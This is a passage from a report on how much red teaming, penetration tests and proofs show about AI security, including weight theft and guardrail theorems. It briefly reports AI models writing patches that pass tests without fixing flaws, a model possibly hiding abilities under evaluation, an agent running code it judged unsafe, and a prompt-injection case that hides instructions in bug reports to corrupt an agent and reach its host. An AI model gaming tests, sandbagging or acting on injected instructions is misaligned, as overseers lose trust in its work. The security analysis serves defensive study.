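
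Kaur correctly adds that in the common-failure case a clean run is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. At those rates, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers or about three, so a run with only one also favours the lower failure rate. This does not reverse the usual asymmetry, because a single harmful answer still proves that the model can fail, even though it is weak evidence of how often it does.

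All these figures assume that the attempts are independent, and this assumption commonly fails in two ways. One is that testers often write many variants of a few basic attacks. If one variant fails, the others in its family probably will too, so 300 such attempts provide less information than 300 independent ones. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 attempts are then equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

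A more serious problem is that a skilled attacker uses each failure to choose the next attempt, so the chance of success rises as the attack goes on. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same effect in guided fuzzing, where earlier inputs steer later ones and statisticians have to correct for the bias. An attacker might have no chance during the first 300 attempts, while mapping the system, and a 5% chance on each attempt after that. Testers who stopped at 300 would record no successful attacks, even though an attacker who went on to 500 would almost certainly get in.

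Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many probes it contains. Each new trial must start again with a different operator and no shared knowledge. This avoids overstating the evidence, but showing that the success rate is low takes many campaigns. After one failed campaign, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate of such campaigns is 95%, and after ten independent failures it is still 26%.

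A constant success rate is sometimes a fair approximation. *Conference Report*, an account of a 1996 meeting on computer assurance, summarises an experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden in which students tried to break into a system. The times to a breach appeared to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours, which implies that the chance of a breach in the next hour does not depend on the hours already spent. Results from students attacking one system may not predict how professional teams that spend months preparing would perform.

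The bound also applies only to attempts like those in the test. If all 300 failed attempts came through a chat window, they put no upper bound on how often an attacker would succeed by bribing an administrator.

### The skill of the testers

Drug trials that report no side effects raise a similar problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. For an attack test, thoroughness means the chance that the team would have found a serious flaw if there was one.

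In a hypothetical group of 200 systems, 100 have a serious flaw, so the chance that any one system is flawed is 50% before testing. A strong team finds the flaw in 70% of the flawed systems and reports no false flaws, so it gives a clean result to 30 flawed systems and all 100 sound ones. A system with a clean result then has a 30 in 130 chance of being flawed, or 23%. A weak team that finds the flaw only 20% of the time, and also reports no false flaws, gives clean results to 80 flawed systems and all 100 sound ones. Its clean result lowers the chance only to 80 in 180, or 44%.

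The chance that a flaw remains after a clean test also depends on how common serious flaws were to begin with. If 90% of such systems have one, a clean result from the strong team still leaves a 73% chance that the tested system does too. Repeated tests can lower the chance further. Two independent clean results from strong teams reduce the original 50% chance to 8%, while it would take six independent clean results from weak teams to do better than one from the strong team. A second team that repeats the first team's methods will tend to miss the same flaws, so its clean result will add little.

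A clean test result is hard to interpret without the team's detection rate. Kaur suggests measuring it with a positive control, a reference model that testers already know to have the dangerous ability. If they can draw out the ability 70% of the time, then 70% is their estimated detection rate for the real test. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the resulting rate. The estimate will be too high if the model under test recognises the evaluation and hides what it can do.

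The example of 200 systems also assumed no false alarms, which is reasonable when a penetration tester must produce a copy of the weights to claim success, but less so in model red teaming, where a determined team may make even an acceptable model break some rule. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. If a model has a 50% chance of being unsafe before the test, a failed campaign lowers that chance to 40%, and a successful one raises it only to 51%. If the campaign succeeded against just 10% of acceptable models, a failure would lower the chance to 10% and a success would raise it to 90%.

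A test with a high attack success rate is informative only if it also separates good systems from bad ones. Published rates are also hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons are between unlike things.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Two teams that test the same system separately can roughly estimate how many flaws both missed by checking how many of their findings overlap. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

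Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team finds half of the first team's 12. If it also finds half of all the flaws in the system, the system has 20. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together the teams find 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so by this estimate about 4 remain unfound.

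With such small numbers, a slight change in the overlap changes the estimate considerably. An overlap of 5 would give a total of 24, and 7 would give 17. The estimate also depends on the teams' findings being independent, which is rarely true of professional testers because they train on the same courses, run the same scanning tools and start with the same well-known weaknesses. These shared methods increase the overlap, which lowers the estimated total.

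A system with 40 flaws shows how large the error can be. Each team has a 50% chance of finding each of the 20 easy flaws and a 5% chance of finding each of the 20 hard ones. On average, each team finds 11 flaws, and about 5 of these, nearly all easy, are found by both teams. The formula then estimates a total of about 24, which is 16 too few. Flaws that neither team could find, such as a weakness in a building that nobody visited, do not affect the estimate. If the teams divide the system between them, the formula can instead overestimate the total, because they will find too few of the same flaws.

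*STADS* (2018) applies a related method to automated software testing. It treats each new program behaviour as a species and estimates the chance that the next input will reveal another one. Since a new vulnerability would count as a new species, the risk that the next input exposes one is no higher than that chance. In one campaign, the chance had fallen to about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. Even then, a machine that tries 1,000 inputs a second would, on average, find a new behaviour within about 14 hours.

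Such estimates may also be too optimistic. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites earlier work that found existing methods significantly underestimate the risk from undiscovered bugs. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking such estimators on artificial programs whose true answers are known. The overlap between two human teams' findings deserves at least as much caution, and is most useful as a warning. If two competent teams share almost no findings, many flaws probably remain, but a large overlap may only mean that they used the same tools.

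### Proof as an alternative to testing

Formal verification avoids the problem of untested cases. Engineers write a mathematical model of a program, specify a property such as "no user can read another user's data", and prove that the property holds in every case the model allows. The proof applies to the real system only if its assumptions about the program, the hardware and the attacker are correct.

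The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, with 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. Researchers proved that it keeps information confidential under a stated policy. A few years later, the Spectre attack violated that guarantee. Spectre exploits the way processors guess which instructions to run next, and reveals secrets through tiny differences in timing. The proof was mathematically correct, but its model did not represent timing. Böhme describes another case, in which a team examined two secure hardware designs that came with formal proofs, identified nine assumptions behind the proofs, and found a successful attack on every assumption.

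The same problem affects cryptography. *Status Report on the First Round*, NIST's account of its competition for a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, discusses DFC, a candidate that offered "provable" security against some forms of attack. Other researchers cast doubt on the value of that proof by using attacks outside its mathematical model.

Formal proof still removes many flaws. *The HACMS program* describes tests of compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. In 2011, John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various compilers, found with a tool called Csmith. The bugs found in CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof of correctness, were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no case in which CompCert translated a program wrongly, though it found such errors in every other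 compiler the team tested.

Certified robustness is a guarantee that a machine learning model gives the same answer to every input within a distance r of a given input x. For an image, the distance might measure the total change in the pixels. In a common method called randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of the image, labels each copy and takes the majority answer. A larger majority supports a larger r. Because the system estimates the majority from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

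Testing 300 altered images shows only how the model handles those 300, while the certificate covers every alteration within a set distance of the original image. An attacker can still exceed that distance by rotating the image or covering part of it. Distance is also a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed, since adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction. And a certificate about the model's answers does not protect the file that holds its weights.

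Testing and proof are therefore most useful together. A proof covers all the cases within its assumptions, and attackers can check whether those assumptions hold in the real system. Böhme proposes a cycle in which engineers prove a property, attack the running system, correct the model when an attack succeeds, and prove the property again. This cycle exposes assumptions that underestimate attackers. Herley notes that no observation would expose the opposite mistake of assuming attackers can do something they can't.

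The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* saw value in both approaches, ranking formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among ways to improve AI security and specifications for high-level red teaming second in cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that three of its contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming.

### What NIST's guardrail theorem proves

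In June 2026 NIST announced a proof that a fixed set of guardrails "is not universally robust against adaptive adversarial prompts". Guardrails are the rules, filters and other checks that stop an AI system from producing forbidden content. The theorem in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which a journal published in May 2026, is narrower than the announcement suggests.

Vassilev considers the set of prompts that a policy blocks. This set is infinite if prompts can have any length, because adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt produces another forbidden prompt. A checker is a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof, and returns 1 only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. According to the theorem, every checker fails to verify at least one true statement, whatever proof it receives.

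The statement in the proof is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a blocked prompt and n is a large number. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

1. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, so the statement is true of infinitely many of them.
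2. Suppose that the checker could verify the statement for some prompt. A programmer could then write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker returns 1.
3. This program is short. The only part that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For n = 1,000,000 that is 20 bits.
4. When n is large enough, the program is shorter than n and yet outputs x. This contradicts the statement that the checker has just verified, so the checker can never verify it.

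The unverifiable truth is about the length of the programs that can generate x, not whether x is harmful or gets past the guardrails. By definition, x is a prompt that the policy blocks. The theorem does not imply Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, because the theorem applies to it and nothing gets through. Such a filter would be useless, so a proof of Vassilev's conclusion would need to assume that the system must answer legitimate prompts and then show that no filter can always tell them from harmful ones.

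Vassilev also offers a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This version has an additional gap, because in one of the proof's two cases the chosen statement is false and so cannot be the unverifiable truth needed to prove the theorem. The length limit also makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle stop them all. Nobody could compile that list in practice, since, as Vassilev observes, the Earth does not have enough resources to test every prompt that fits into a current model.

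This practical limit, together with experiments that measure how often attacks on models succeed, supports NIST's advice better than the theorem does. NIST recommends constant red teaming, regular updates to the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev aims to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. Testers can gather evidence about the resources an attack requires, but they can't show that the guardrails are unbreakable, however many attacks fail.

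## Penetration testing of AI infrastructure

Developers train, store and run AI models on computer networks, and a penetration test is the usual way to attack such networks with permission. The procedure is older than today's AI systems. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by NIST as SP 800-115, divides it into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Repairs and a retest should follow the report.

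### From permission to retest

Before testing whether anyone could copy the weights of its newest model, a developer agrees on written rules of engagement with the testers. The rules list the systems the testers may attack, the methods and hours they may use, and when they must stop. Management has to approve the rules before testing starts. The testers should also check that every network address on the list belongs to the developer. This matters for AI companies because many of them rent computers from cloud providers that also serve other customers.

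Testers begin discovery by searching public records, scanning the network for active machines and noting which software each machine runs. They then compare that software with databases of known vulnerabilities and with their own experience. Automated scanners make this comparison quickly, but they often report flaws that do not exist. They also rate each flaw separately, so they can miss a serious danger that several minor flaws create together.

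In the attack phase, the testers try to exploit the suspected flaws, and each success proves that a flaw is real. A first success seldom gives full access. It might give the testers access to one engineer's account, which they then use to look for the next weakness. They alternate between discovery and attack until they reach the weights, run out of time or come to a step that would cause damage. In that last case, they can stop and report that they could have gone further.

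Testers keep logs throughout the test. Their final report describes each weakness, rates its risk and recommends a fix. Scarfone and colleagues also advise organisations to look for root causes. If testers got in through a former employee's account, closing it fixes that weakness, but others like it will appear if nobody is responsible for closing accounts when staff leave.

After the repair, the testers should repeat the original attack, try new routes to the same flaw, and check that the repair has not broken anything else. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two AI models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, repair six serious software flaws under varied conditions. The models seldom produced a complete repair. They often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the underlying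 cause.

### What the testers know in advance

In a black-box test, the testers start with little more than the target's name or network addresses. In a white-box test, they also receive design documents, source code and often accounts. A grey-box test falls in between, and the testers might receive an ordinary user's login and a rough plan of the network.

The choice between black-box and white-box testing changes what a clean result means. In a ten-day black-box test, a team might spend seven days working out the layout of the network and three days attacking it. If the team fails, the controls may be strong, or the team may have spent too long learning the layout. An OC3 criminal group has several months, so it would have time to learn the layout and still attack. A white-box team could spend nearly all ten days on attacks, so its failure is better evidence that the controls work.

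When an attack succeeds, however, a black-box result is more alarming than a white-box one because the attack required no inside knowledge. After a white-box success, the developer may object that a real attacker would not have had such knowledge. This objection is sometimes weak. An IBM team that had access to a commercial AI assistant's code while testing it judged that the access had only saved time, since a determined attacker could have learned much the same by using the product.

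Evaluators testing a standard should start with the knowledge that attackers have in its threat model. SL3 is meant to withstand employees as well as criminal groups, so a black-box test from outside would leave out employees, one of its main attackers. White-box testing also has a weakness, because design documents can lead testers away from a server that the designers forgot. If the same people test from both outside and inside, they should do the outside test first so that they do not use inside knowledge in it.

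### What an AI developer adds to the target

An AI developer has the same email servers and staff laptops as any other company, plus several systems that are specific to its work.

| System | What an attacker could gain | What testers would try to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | A copy of the model | Whether any account, backup or test machine offers a way around the approved route |
| Training clusters (linked machines that train a model) | Partly trained weights, training code, computing power | Whether one user's job can reach another user's files |
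| Data pipelines | A chance to plant malicious training examples | Whether an outsider can change data after the developer has checked it |
| Model-serving systems | Customers' conversations, weights held in memory | Whether a customer's request can reach the machine underneath the model |
| Tools that agents can call | Everything the agent has permission to do | Whether text from an outsider can make the agent misuse those permissions |

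Training saves many intermediate copies of a model's weights, and a popular model runs on many machines at once, so a penetration test of the main storage server alone would miss most of the places where a thief could find a copy.

Agents are AI systems that act through software tools, for example by searching files or running commands. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes the IBM team's 2025 tests of two commercial agent products. Earlier research had mostly covered open-source agents, and commercial ones might have been safer because companies review their code more strictly.

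The first product is an assistant that reads bug reports and proposes fixes. The testers assumed an attacker who could read the code and file bug reports but not change anything. Such an attacker could hide instructions in a report and corrupt the assistant's proposed fix. The testers also used the assistant to reach its host machine, which was poorly isolated, and from there they could access stored code from other projects. The models ran on separate machines, so this test provides little evidence about whether their weights could be stolen.

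The second product lets customers build their own agents and run their own code, but the platform did not isolate that code properly. The testers found internal system information, along with data left over from earlier sessions that could have exposed one customer's files to another. At one point the model identified the code the testers had asked for as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway.

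### Testing a single requirement

The developer of the bug-fixing assistant had relied on user approval, reasoning that a user who asked the assistant to work on a report consented to everything it then did. A standard might word this as "a person must approve each task before an agent starts it". The attack worked even with that approval, because the person giving it could not see the hidden instructions. The developer had followed its rule, so this was a case of insufficiency. It shows that approval is not enough, although approval may still stop cruder attacks.

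Eykholt and colleagues refuted two other assumptions in the same way. The assistant checked commands against lists of permitted and forbidden ones, but some permitted commands could do more than the developers realised. The team had also trusted its cloud infrastructure because ordinary applications had already run on it. Agents are harder to contain than those applications because they write and run new code in response to text from outsiders.

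It is harder to confirm that a requirement is met. SL3 requires that weights be used only through software that hinders copying. To test this, an organization might give testers a researcher's login, a plan of the network and ten days to copy the weights.

| Result | What it shows about the requirement |
|---|---|
| They copy the weights from a backup outside the restricted software | The developer did not conform, so the test says nothing about whether the rule works |
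| They copy the weights through a flaw in the restricted software | The developer conforms and the theft still works, so the rule is insufficient |
| They fail to copy the weights | The rule has some support, for this kind of login and ten days of effort |

An examiner should look for stray copies before the test starts. Otherwise the testers may spend their ten days proving a non-conformity that a cheaper passive evaluation could have found.

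### What time limits and exclusions leave out

Real attackers can take as long as they need, while a tester's contract usually ends after a week or two. This difference matters most for controls that work by slowing a thief down, such as SL4's hardware limits on the rate of output. If a weight file is 1,000 gigabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, copying the whole file takes at least 100 days. The system is therefore certain to pass a ten-day test that counts only a complete theft as a failure. The testers should instead try to exceed the limit, and also see whether they can copy at the permitted rate for all ten days without being stopped.

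Exclusions also protect the client. Penetration tests can crash machines, and a crash during a training run could be expensive, so a developer may offer the testers a duplicate of its cluster. The IBM team likewise attacked the bug-fixing assistant in an isolated copy. But a duplicate may lack the old accounts, temporary fixes and careless shortcuts that build up on the real system. Contracts may also forbid deceiving staff or attacking suppliers. Each exclusion leaves untested a route an attacker could use, so a clean report is misleading unless it lists the exclusions.

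Scarfone and colleagues suggest that one penetration test a year may be enough, given the cost and risk, with cheaper scans in between. That advice suits a stable office network better than an AI developer that adds clusters and agent tools every few months, because the results of a yearly test would soon be out of date.

### AI agents as penetration testers

AI could make frequent testing affordable. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison with professionals in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They recruited ten professionals, paid each $2,000 and let them attack a university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. Each professional had a student-level account and four days of access, with up to ten hours of active work. The researchers also ran six existing AI agent systems on the same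 network, along with ARTEMIS, a new system in which a supervising model directs several others and a separate component checks findings before submission.

The researchers scored each finding on technical difficulty and severity. They tested two versions of ARTEMIS, one using only GPT-5 and one using a mixture of models, and counted the first ten hours of each run.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Total score | Place among the 15 that scored | Cost per hour |
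|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | 1st | About $60 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | 2nd | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | 7th | $18 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | 11th | Not given |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 | 13th | About $60 |

The version that beat nine of the ten professionals cost about as much per hour as a professional, at the rate Lin and colleagues use for comparison. They highlight the low cost of the $18-an-hour version, but it beat only five professionals, and nearly half of its findings were false. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false findings. Three of the existing agents found nothing, two because they refused the task.

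ARTEMIS and the professionals missed different flaws. ARTEMIS struggled with graphical interfaces and missed a critical flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had abandoned because their browsers would not load its page. When given hints about four flaws it had missed, the GPT-5 version found all four, so its main difficulty was identifying where to look.

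The professionals' results are just as useful for interpreting a clean report. Together they found 49 different valid flaws, but no individual found more than 13, so even the best tester missed almost three-quarters of them. Most of the flaws were each found by only one or two people.

The comparison has limits. Each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, and the sample was too small for statistical tests. The university's IT staff knew about the study and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The rules also barred phishing, disruption and attacks on outside suppliers. But the AI models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results probably understate what current agents can do.

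PentestGPT v2, an agent system described in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), entered a live hacking competition in 2025 that used 13 new machines with no published solutions. It broke into ten of them, solving all eight easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones and neither of the two hardest. It placed in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. Its developers take this as a sign that the system is ready for typical company networks. Conde, Mendes and colleagues are more cautious about such tests in *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), because a fixed goal in a simplified setting gives limited guidance about real targets.

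In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 participants into 20 pairs by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI assistant. Each participant then had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a test network. Participants with the assistant produced more valid findings, covered more machines and more often found flaws on the internal network, although someone without it had the highest individual score. The same assistant working alone never gained a foothold on an internal machine. It ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so a stronger model might have done better.

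Testing outside the authorised scope also rose sharply among people who used the assistant, whereas Lin and colleagues saw none while staff watched their agents continuously. An AI developer that lets testers use such tools near rented or shared machines should therefore enforce the scope with technical barriers as well as written rules. Yu and colleagues also found that participants with the same assistant tended to follow similar attack paths, so two clean results from teams that use the same model may be less independent than they appear.

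### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered unusually capable at hacking, to help them secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of exploitation ability. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no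 other model had completed it.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline. Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so part of the increase may be due to extra searching. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it searched better than earlier tools.

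Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. Skill at exploitation helps with both, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real. Penetration testers therefore need less effort to check each finding. The later Mythos 5 is modestly better at these tasks.

### The repair backlog

Finding flaws faster improves security only if someone fixes them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, including Linux, which runs on many AI training clusters. The models find most of these flaws without penetration testing, but organizations that hire penetration testers also have to get the flaws fixed.

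According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed on 2 November 2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that a further 4,866 had gone to the maintainers of the affected programs. By this count, about 4% of the reported flaws were recorded as fixed.

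The true share is probably higher, because the ledger appears to lag behind the repairs. On the same date, the dashboard that accompanies the ledger showed 629 repaired flaws (Anthropic, 2026). It had shown 421 in September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), so Anthropic's own count rose by 208 between September and November, while the ledger added only 15. VulnCheck cites the ledger's small increase as evidence that repairs have stalled, but the dashboard figures suggest that they have continued.

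Even the more favourable count shows a growing backlog. A post on the security site Openwall (2026) preserves the dashboard's figures from May.

| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Repaired | Not yet repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 (6%) | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 (12%) | 4,458 |

The share of flaws repaired doubled, but the number awaiting repair tripled. Some of the reports still waiting may not need a repair. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check, and curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 reports they had assessed or begun to assess. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says this figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers will not fix. The backlog covers only open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that companies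 such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair flaws in their own products without an entry in the ledger.

Checking candidate flaws is also a bottleneck. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 because it had too few human reviewers, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service lets maintainers request scans of their own programs but leaves more of the checking to them.

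A standard that requires frequent penetration tests could create the same backlog inside an AI company if, like PCI DSS, it sets no deadline for repairs. Setting a deadline for each severity level would fill that gap, provided that a flaw counts as unrepaired until a retest fails to exploit it.

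## Red team exercises against whole organisations

A red team usually works in secret and may pursue its goal by any route the rules allow, including through a supplier. The exercise therefore tests how soon an AI developer's security staff notice the attack and whether their response stops it. A penetration test seldom shows whether staff would notice a thief, because they often know about the test and the testers have little reason to hide.

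Red teaming and penetration testing suit different purposes. Red teams look for one path to their goal and may ignore flaws off that path, so their reports are a poor substitute for a full list of weaknesses. A penetration test of the weight-storage server might find 15 flaws without revealing that nobody reads the server's alerts at night.

### A threat-led test of a bank

Financial regulators have written detailed rules for these exercises. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme uses intelligence about real attackers to design tests of British financial firms. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks developed a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which the ECB published in May 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made such tests compulsory for many large financial firms. Significant banks must run one at least every three years, according to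 A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains that penetration tests are not enough for these firms because the tests examine technical flaws, often in one system at a time, whereas a targeted attack exploits people, procedures and technology together.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the steps of a DORA test. A financial authority tells a bank that it must carry one out. The bank appoints a small control team to manage the test, and hardly anyone else on its staff is allowed to know about it. Within six months of the notice, the bank submits a document listing the important functions that the testers will attack.

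An outside company then studies who might attack the bank and how, which typically takes about four weeks. It looks for weak points and proposes several attack scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. At most one may depart from known threats, for example by anticipating a method attackers have not yet used. The authority must approve the resulting threat report.

The testers turn the scenarios into a plan with specific objectives, called flags. They attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks and report progress weekly. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a password or details of an internal network, so they can try the next stage. If an employee notices the attack, the control team proposes a way to continue without revealing that it is a test.

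When the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the defenders write their own, and the two sides replay the exercise together, comparing each of the testers' actions with what the defenders saw and did. They also hold a joint session, known as purple teaming, in which they can try attacks that the testers had to leave out.

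The replay helps to explain why an attack went unnoticed. Suppose the testers copied a customer database at two in the morning. If the bank's tools missed it, the bank needs better tools, but if they raised an alert that nobody read, the bank needs to change how its staff work.

At the end, the bank submits a repair plan that lists each finding's root cause, the person or department responsible and an expected completion date. The bank proposes the dates, and the European Commission does not require the plan to include a retest. The test has no pass or fail result because the ECB intends it as a way to learn, so a bank can complete the process correctly even if the testers reached every flag. Anyone using such an exercise to judge a security standard would have to decide beforehand which outcomes count against the standard.

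### Weapon systems that officials thought secure

In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found a wide gap between how secure officials believed their systems were and what testers could do to them. Its auditors read the reports of security tests on selected weapon systems that the Department of Defense was developing between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials from nine weapon programmes.

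Nearly every major programme that the department tested in those years had flaws that could endanger the weapon's mission. A two-person team got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team downloaded 100 gigabytes of data. Several systems used commercial software with its default password, which the testers could look up on the internet.

Operators often failed to notice the red teams. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went undetected even though it was deliberately "noisy". One system's intrusion alarm recognised the attack, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. When testers imitated an attack by rebooting a different system, its operators suspected nothing because it often crashed.

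Many of the officials, including some whose systems had never undergone a security test, nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure. They based this belief on the controls they had applied. One system limited each user's access by role, and a checklist would have recorded that control as present. But the system sent internal messages without encryption, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

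Some of the flaws were already known. One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and testers used the remaining ones to take control again. Officials said they had found a solution but that nobody had put it in place because of a contractor's error.

GAO did not compare each system's compliance record with its test results, so its findings cannot show how often compliance records are misleading. It also chose the nine programmes deliberately rather than at random, and some of the flaws may have disappeared before the weapons entered service. Most of the tests lasted a few days to a few weeks and examined a single system. They were therefore closer to penetration tests than to exercises against a whole organisation, although they also measured detection and response. On the other hand, the testers mostly used simple or moderately advanced techniques,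 and a capable state would have had better tools and far more time.

### Intruders inside a federal agency

In 2023, CISA ran an exercise against a large civilian agency of the US government. Its team spent about five months imitating a foreign state's hackers without warning the agency's defenders, then about three months working with the defenders. The team took over both main parts of the agency's network and used them to enter a partner organisation's network. Audits rarely examine routes between organisations, partly because no single organisation owns the whole route.

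The defenders did not detect the team during those five months. They had many of the controls that a checklist would ask for, but the controls worked badly in practice:

- Security software caught several of the team's tools, but staff did not review its alerts every day.
- A central system for managing accounts blocked some common techniques. However, it did not cover two powerful accounts whose passwords were more than eight years old.
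- The defenders did not monitor one type of network traffic because they believed that their parent organisation was doing so.
- A system administrator investigated suspicious activity for weeks without the agency's security centre knowing.

An interviewer might have recorded the belief about the parent organisation as a fact. The agency had also run its own red team exercises, and its defenders were used to catching that team's methods. CISA's team used different methods and avoided nearly all of the defenders' detection rules. Repeated exercises by the same testers can therefore make defenders look better than they are.

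Long exercises are especially useful for testing controls that depend on detection, such as SL4's limit on output. If the limit means that stealing a weight file takes 100 days, as in the earlier example, defenders who overlooked an intruder for five months would still lose the whole file. The agency's tools did not flag 8 gigabytes of traffic that the team generated in one afternoon.

Other exercises had more mixed results. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes one at an American critical infrastructure organisation, where security staff had warned managers about outdated software on a web server and the managers had accepted the risk. The staff later installed a firewall but left it in monitoring mode, so it could record attacks but not block them. CISA's team entered through that server, using a hidden access tool that an earlier outside tester had probably left behind. A passive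 evaluation might have credited the organisation with a documented risk decision, a firewall and a programme of outside testing, although each of these either contributed to the weakness or failed to remove it.

The defenders at this organisation caught part of the attack. After CISA notified them of the flaw in the server, they removed the team from all but four machines and delayed its access to several sensitive systems. They eventually agreed to stop interfering so that the exercise could continue. The team never reached the network that contained the industrial equipment. Towards the end, it carried out 13 deliberately visible actions to provoke a response. One was a harmless imitation of ransomware, which is software that locks files and demands payment. Only two of the nine users who saw it reported it.

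CISA (2023) describes another exercise, against a large critical infrastructure organisation whose security it considered mature. The organisation never detected the team, even when the team tried to trigger a response. But requests for additional proof of identity kept the team out of one sensitive business system, and the team ran out of time before it could carry out its plan for another. This result is some evidence that the extra login step works. It is much weaker evidence that the other system was secure, because a real attacker could have stayed longer.

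These three cases show that an organisation can have monitoring tools, firewalls and experienced staff and still overlook an intruder for months. The organisations are not a random sample, so the cases cannot establish how common such failures are.

### Matching the testers to the attacker

RAND's highest security levels are meant to stop attackers far more capable than most red teams. According to *AI Security Priorities*, developers can generally hire commercial teams to imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, though often at a high price. No commercial service can fully imitate OC5 attackers, so a commercial team's failure to steal a model's weights is little evidence that a system meets SL5.

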